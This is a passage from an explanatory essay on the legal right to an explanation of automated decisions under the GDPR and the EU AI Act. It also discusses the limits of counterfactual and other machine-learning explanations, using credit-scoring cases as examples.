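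The ruling that a formula is not enough fits Selbst and Powles's call for a flexible form. But it counts against their claim that anyone who can explain the system can also explain the decision, because the agency could have disclosed its whole system and still fallen short of what the Court required. On this point, the Court's position is closest to Malgieri and Comandé's demand for information that people can actually read.

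Loredan reasonably says that the judgment only "arguably" confirmed a right to explanation. The Court mentioned an explanation of the result in its reasoning, but its formal answer refers only to the procedure and principles applied to the person's data. A controller could therefore argue, though weakly, that a clear general account of the method and a list of the data used are enough. The Court also held that people must be able to understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it, and a list of data does not give reasons. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise describes an explanation of how the decision "was taken in respect of him or her". But the Court let national courts decide how specific the reasons must be, and two of them could reasonably require different amounts of detail from the same agency.

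### The AI Act and the proposal to reword Article 22

Legislators have meanwhile created a second right. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* is titled "Right to explanation of individual decision-making", a phrase that the GDPR's negotiators kept out of that law's articles. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right still applies when a human relies on the system's output to decide. The organisation that uses the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For a refused loan, this would normally be the bank, whereas under the EU SCHUFA judgment the credit agency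 owes the GDPR explanation. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will add less if the Court of Justice interprets the GDPR more broadly.

The starting date of the right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has become less clear. The act originally set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the wording of Article 86 unchanged but postponed the obligations for the high-risk systems it covers to 2 December 2027. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, dates that the amendments do not specifically address are unchanged. If that includes Article 86, the right has applied since August 2026. However, a bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply.

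In November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed to reword Article 22 of the GDPR itself as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Instead of a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, the article would list the conditions under which controllers may make them. A company could also rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, reported that a draft compromise among the governments appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22, which EDRi welcomed. That early draft preceded the governments' negotiating position, which they agreed on 21 October 2026 with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Negotiations cannot begin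 until the European Parliament also has a position, which Rudl expected in February 2027.

The right that CK won could also change without an amendment to Article 22, because people exercise it through access requests. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission's proposal would let controllers refuse access requests they judge abusive, or charge for them.

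## Would an explanation help the person who receives it?

CK had been trying to get an explanation from Dun and Bradstreet Austria for more than five years when the Court of Justice recognised a right to one in 2025. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) had already questioned how much people gain from such a right. They argued that people harmed by algorithms often need something other than an explanation, and that the explanations computer scientists can produce often don't help the people who ask for them.

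### Harms that an explanation does not repair

Edwards and Veale tested the GDPR's rights against cases that had alarmed the press. In one, the American retailer Target analysed customers' purchases to predict who was pregnant and send them suitable offers. According to a magazine story that has since become an urban legend, a teenage girl received these offers before her father knew that she was pregnant. She might have learned from an explanation which purchases led to the prediction, but it would have come too late to keep her pregnancy from her father.

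The Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney studied the adverts that Google AdSense showed alongside searches for 2,184 names associated with race. Names associated with Black people brought up far more adverts containing the word "arrest". On one of the two websites she examined, these names were 25% more likely to produce an advert suggesting an arrest record.

Under the GDPR, Google would probably not have owed Sweeney an explanation. She would have had to show that an advert she was free to ignore affected her significantly. The stricter rules on sensitive data might have helped if the system had used her race, but she would have needed an explanation of its inputs to prove that it had. The EU SCHUFA judgment has since given "decision" a broad meaning, but that would not make the effect of a single advert significant.

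The third case did reach the Court of Justice. Mario Costeja González asked Google to remove a link to an old newspaper page about a debt he had long since repaid, and he won in 2014. He apparently had no interest in why Google's algorithm ranked the page so high, and an explanation would not have removed the link.

Edwards and Veale admit that these cases may not be typical, and that an explanation may well help someone overturn a refusal of credit, bail or welfare. This concession is large because the two leading judgments on Article 22 both concern credit. The press cases show that the right cannot remedy every algorithmic harm, but it may still help a refused borrower.

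### Group harms and the "transparency fallacy"

Sweeney's case also shows how poorly individual rights fit harms to groups. The adverts mattered because of how the system treated Black people in general, whereas data protection law gives each person rights over her own data. Edwards and Veale develop this point in their 2018 sequel, arguing that most algorithmic bias is inadvertent, so it won't be written into the code and may become visible only when someone compares the results for all users. Even researchers with the whole dataset struggle to find it, and a refused applicant has much less to go on, even with an accurate account of her own case.

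People could in principle pool their explanations, but EU countries have few class actions and somebody would have to organise the effort. During a British general election, volunteers installed a browser tool called WhoTargetsMe to record the political adverts aimed at them, and the data they collected was partial and unrepresentative.

A person with a purely individual complaint still has to do a lot of work. Edwards and Veale write that access requests take so much time and persistence that mainly journalists and insiders use them effectively. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to obtain an explanation, understand it and challenge the decision. Edwards and Veale use the term "transparency fallacy" for the belief that a right to information gives such people control. They compare it with online consent, which was supposed to protect privacy but became a box that people tick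 without reading the policy. They fear that an ineffective right will make it seem that legislators have dealt with the problem.

CK's experience supports their argument about the burden, but the comparison with consent is weaker. A borrower gives up nothing by never asking for an explanation, whereas a customer who ticks a consent box gives the company a permission it can rely on later.

### What machine-learning explanations can offer

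Edwards and Veale distinguish explanations by what they explain. A *model-centric* explanation explains the system. It can cover the model's purpose and type, its training data, its accuracy for different groups, the tests its developers ran, and a simplified account of how it turns inputs into results. Everyone receives the same information. A regulator could use it, but a borrower who is refused a loan will not learn from it why she was refused.

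A *subject-centric* explanation starts from one person's data. Anyone who can run the model can produce one, before a decision as well as after it. Edwards and Veale list four kinds, which answer different questions:

- What change in my data would have changed the result?
- Which people in the training data are most like me?
- What are the characteristics of people who received similar treatment?
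- How confident is the system about me, and does it misjudge people like me more often than average?

An applicant who learns that the system often misjudges people like her has grounds for a challenge even if she never learns why it refused her. Edwards and Veale also cite a 1987 experiment in which subject-centric explanations helped people complete tasks far better than model-centric ones, although both kinds contained the same amount of information.

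How much an explanation reveals of a company's trade secrets depends largely on the method used to produce it. Producing a *decompositional* explanation requires access to the model's own weights or structure. Simple regressions are easy to explain this way, but deep neural networks need extra methods. To produce a *pedagogical* explanation, a developer sends the model many inputs and fits a simpler model to its outputs, without looking inside the original. An outsider who can query the system may be able to do this without the company's help. Most pedagogical explanations cover only cases similar to one person's, so a competitor could not easily use them to rebuild the full model.

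The simpler model is never a perfect copy. If it were, the company could use it instead of the original. A simplified model captures the main pattern but misses unusual cases. Edwards and Veale worried that its errors would fall on people with unusual data, who may be the most likely to receive a surprising refusal and ask why. They noted that nobody had yet tested this.

Models with many variables are also harder to explain. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 combinations, and thirty allow more than a billion, so nobody can describe how a model treats every combination. Subject-centric explanations reduce this problem by covering only cases similar to one person's, but interactions between variables can make even these explanations confusing. Suppose a lender deducts points for a recent move only from tenants who have also changed jobs. A recent move then has no single weight that the lender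 could report. In some models, a refused applicant could succeed by either raising or lowering the same figure, which she could reasonably find puzzling.

Some features also mean nothing to the person who receives the explanation. LinkedIn said it held more than 100,000 variables on each user. Such variables can include how long someone takes to click, or text they type and then delete. Even an accurate list of the variables that most influenced a decision might not give the person a reason they could recognise or dispute.

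### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed a way to avoid many of these problems. Wachter and Mittelstadt had co-written the paper denying that the GDPR contains a right to explanation. They still denied it, but thought controllers should explain their decisions anyway, including favourable ones and those in which a human took part. For example, a lender might tell a customer that it refused her loan because she earned £30,000 and would have approved it if she had earned £45,000. She does not have to understand the model, and the lender discloses very little of it.

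Finding a counterfactual is an optimisation problem. To train a model, a developer adjusts its weights until its outputs fit the data. To find a counterfactual, the developer leaves the weights alone and adjusts the person's data until the output changes, keeping the adjustment as small as possible:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f_w(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the person's real data, $x'$ the altered data, $f_w(x')$ the model's output for $x'$, and $y'$ the output she wants. The squared term measures how far the model's output is from $y'$, and $d$ measures how far the altered data are from the real data. In practice the developer raises $\lambda$, the weight on the squared term, until the output is close enough to $y'$.

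The result depends heavily on how the developer defines the distance $d$. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies across the dataset, and then adding up the scaled changes. This tends to produce explanations in which only a few features change.

"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" tests several ways of measuring the distance between a person's real data and the altered data that would change a prediction. It uses a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, admission test score and race. One white student had a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. With an unscaled distance, the explanation was that the student would get an average prediction with a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that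 normally ends at 4, and a test score of 20.6. With the recommended distance and the same network, the answer was a test score of 34.9 and no change in grades.

The counterfactuals for the two Black students in the examples raised their test scores and also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part. They think large-scale statistical analysis is likely to be a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

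The invented lender's applicant, who scored 610 and needed 650, has more than one counterfactual:

- Without the missed payment, she scores 650 and gets the loan.
- With 20,000 euros more income, she also scores 650 and gets the loan.
- Without the recent move, she scores 640, and the lender still refuses her.

The lender can therefore truthfully say that the missed payment made the difference, or that her income did. If the lender chooses the smallest change, its answer depends on how much the other customers vary. Suppose the median absolute deviation is one missed payment and 10,000 euros of income. Removing the missed payment is then a change of 1 and the extra 20,000 euros of income a change of 2, so the missed payment is the closer counterfactual. If the deviation for income is 25,000 euros, the extra income is a change of only 0.8 and becomes the closer one.

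Wachter and colleagues say explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, and change the outcome next time. The lender's choice affects all three. If the lender mentions the missed payment, the applicant can check her bank statements and contest the refusal if the record is wrong. If the lender mentions only her income, she may never discover the error. But if she really did miss the payment, the statement about income is more useful for next time, because she can't undo a missed payment but might find a better-paid job. Neither statement mentions her move, which lowered her score by 30 points. She would learn that the move counted against her only from a combined counterfactual, such as "you would have reached 650 if you had stayed at your old address and earned 5,000 euros more."

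Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals and taking into account what each person can change, but they leave the method of choosing the counterfactuals to later work. A lender that preferred not to discuss its deduction for moves could give the applicant two true explanations that both omit it.

Counterfactuals are also more useful for contesting facts than for contesting rules. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites Vredenburgh's 2022 argument that people need explanations for "informed self-advocacy". A counterfactual lets the applicant argue her case quite well if the lender has recorded a missed payment that never happened, but if she thinks 40 points is too harsh a penalty, she needs to know the rule itself.

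### What recent studies found

A counterfactual can be true of the model and still mislead someone who acts on it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give an example in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. A bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns 50,000 dollars and has 4,000 dollars in her account, and tells her she would need 14,000. She saves for two years and applies again, assuming that having more than 14,000 dollars cannot hurt and that being 34 makes no difference.

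Both assumptions hold for the invented lender, which ignores age and never deducts points for money. They can fail with a random forest, where increasing the same feature further may turn an approval back into a refusal. The applicant cannot tell from the explanation which kind of model the bank uses. The bank may also have replaced its model by the time she returns. To address this, Wachter and colleagues suggested that the bank could promise her the loan by contract if she meets the stated terms within a set period.

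Methods other than counterfactuals share this difficulty. SHAP, one of the most widely used, gives each feature a positive or negative share of the result. Günther and colleagues cite a 2025 mathematical result that such shares are informative only about sufficiently simple models, and that counterfactuals are uninformative about arbitrarily complex ones. Yet people need explanations most when the model is complex. Günther and colleagues also cite research showing that developers can manipulate both kinds of explanation to mislead people.

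Their remedy is an "explanation card", on which the company states how far the explanation holds. Their example, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. It also says that this will work only if she does not open a checking account, that her housing does not matter, and that changing jobs might alter the result. The card is more useful than the bare counterfactual, and it reveals a strange rule about checking accounts that she might want to dispute. But the company has to work out these limits and be willing to publish them.

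There is less evidence on whether people understand explanations. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues showed legal experts several kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and counterfactuals, in a fictional case about a bank loan. They collected nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information, and had mixed views on whether they complied with the GDPR. They tended to judge an explanation by whether it would let people exercise their rights, which is close to Selbst and Powles's functional test.

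Nine hand-picked experts cannot represent the public, but if specialists in law and technology find an explanation hard to understand, an ordinary borrower is unlikely to find it easy. The most direct test of Edwards and Veale's doubts would be to track real applicants and see whether an explanation helped them overturn a refusal, which State and colleagues did not do.

### Alternatives to explanation

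Edwards and Veale looked for better remedies elsewhere in the GDPR, including two individual rights. Under Article 17, people can have their data erased in some circumstances, and under Article 20, they can move data they have provided from one company to another. Neither right gives a person much power over a model. Removing one customer's records from the training data will hardly change the model, so a whole group would have to act together. According to the Article 29 Working Party, the right to move data does not cover what a company has inferred about someone, which may be what that person objects to most.

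Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties that apply before anyone suffers harm. Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the design stage. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing, which covers most systems that make important automated decisions about people. If the risk would remain high, the controller must consult the regulator, which can ban the system. These duties protect people who would never file a request. But controllers do not have to publish the assessments, and Edwards and Veale feared the process could become form-filling.

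The GDPR also encourages voluntary certification, with standards that could differ between sectors such as housing and credit. But privacy seals have a poor record. Edwards and Veale explain in their sequel that a certifier depends on fees from its members and so hesitates to punish them. The American seal TrustE had a long history of overlooking its members' data breaches.

Someone independent therefore has to check the systems. Regulators can do so, but they are short of money and technical staff. Under Article 80, a person can ask a non-profit organisation to complain on her behalf, and member states may let such organisations act without being asked. To find bias, these groups would need access to models and training data, and courts have been reluctant to order that access. Edwards and Veale suggest secure depositories where outside experts could examine both without making them public.

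Margot Kaminski, who reviewed the 2017 paper for the legal site Jotwell, admired its survey of alternatives but thought Edwards and Veale dismissed individual explanations too lightly. She argued that impact assessments and certification also depend on transparency, because without public oversight companies may capture the system or regulators may miss what outside experts and civil society could tell them. She added that explaining a decision to the person affected respects their dignity and helps make the decision legitimate.

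CK's case partly supports Kaminski's reply, because a complaint about one refused phone contract led to a ruling that applies to every credit agency making such decisions. An organisation acting under Article 80 could collect the agencies' explanations from many applicants and look for patterns that no single applicant could see.
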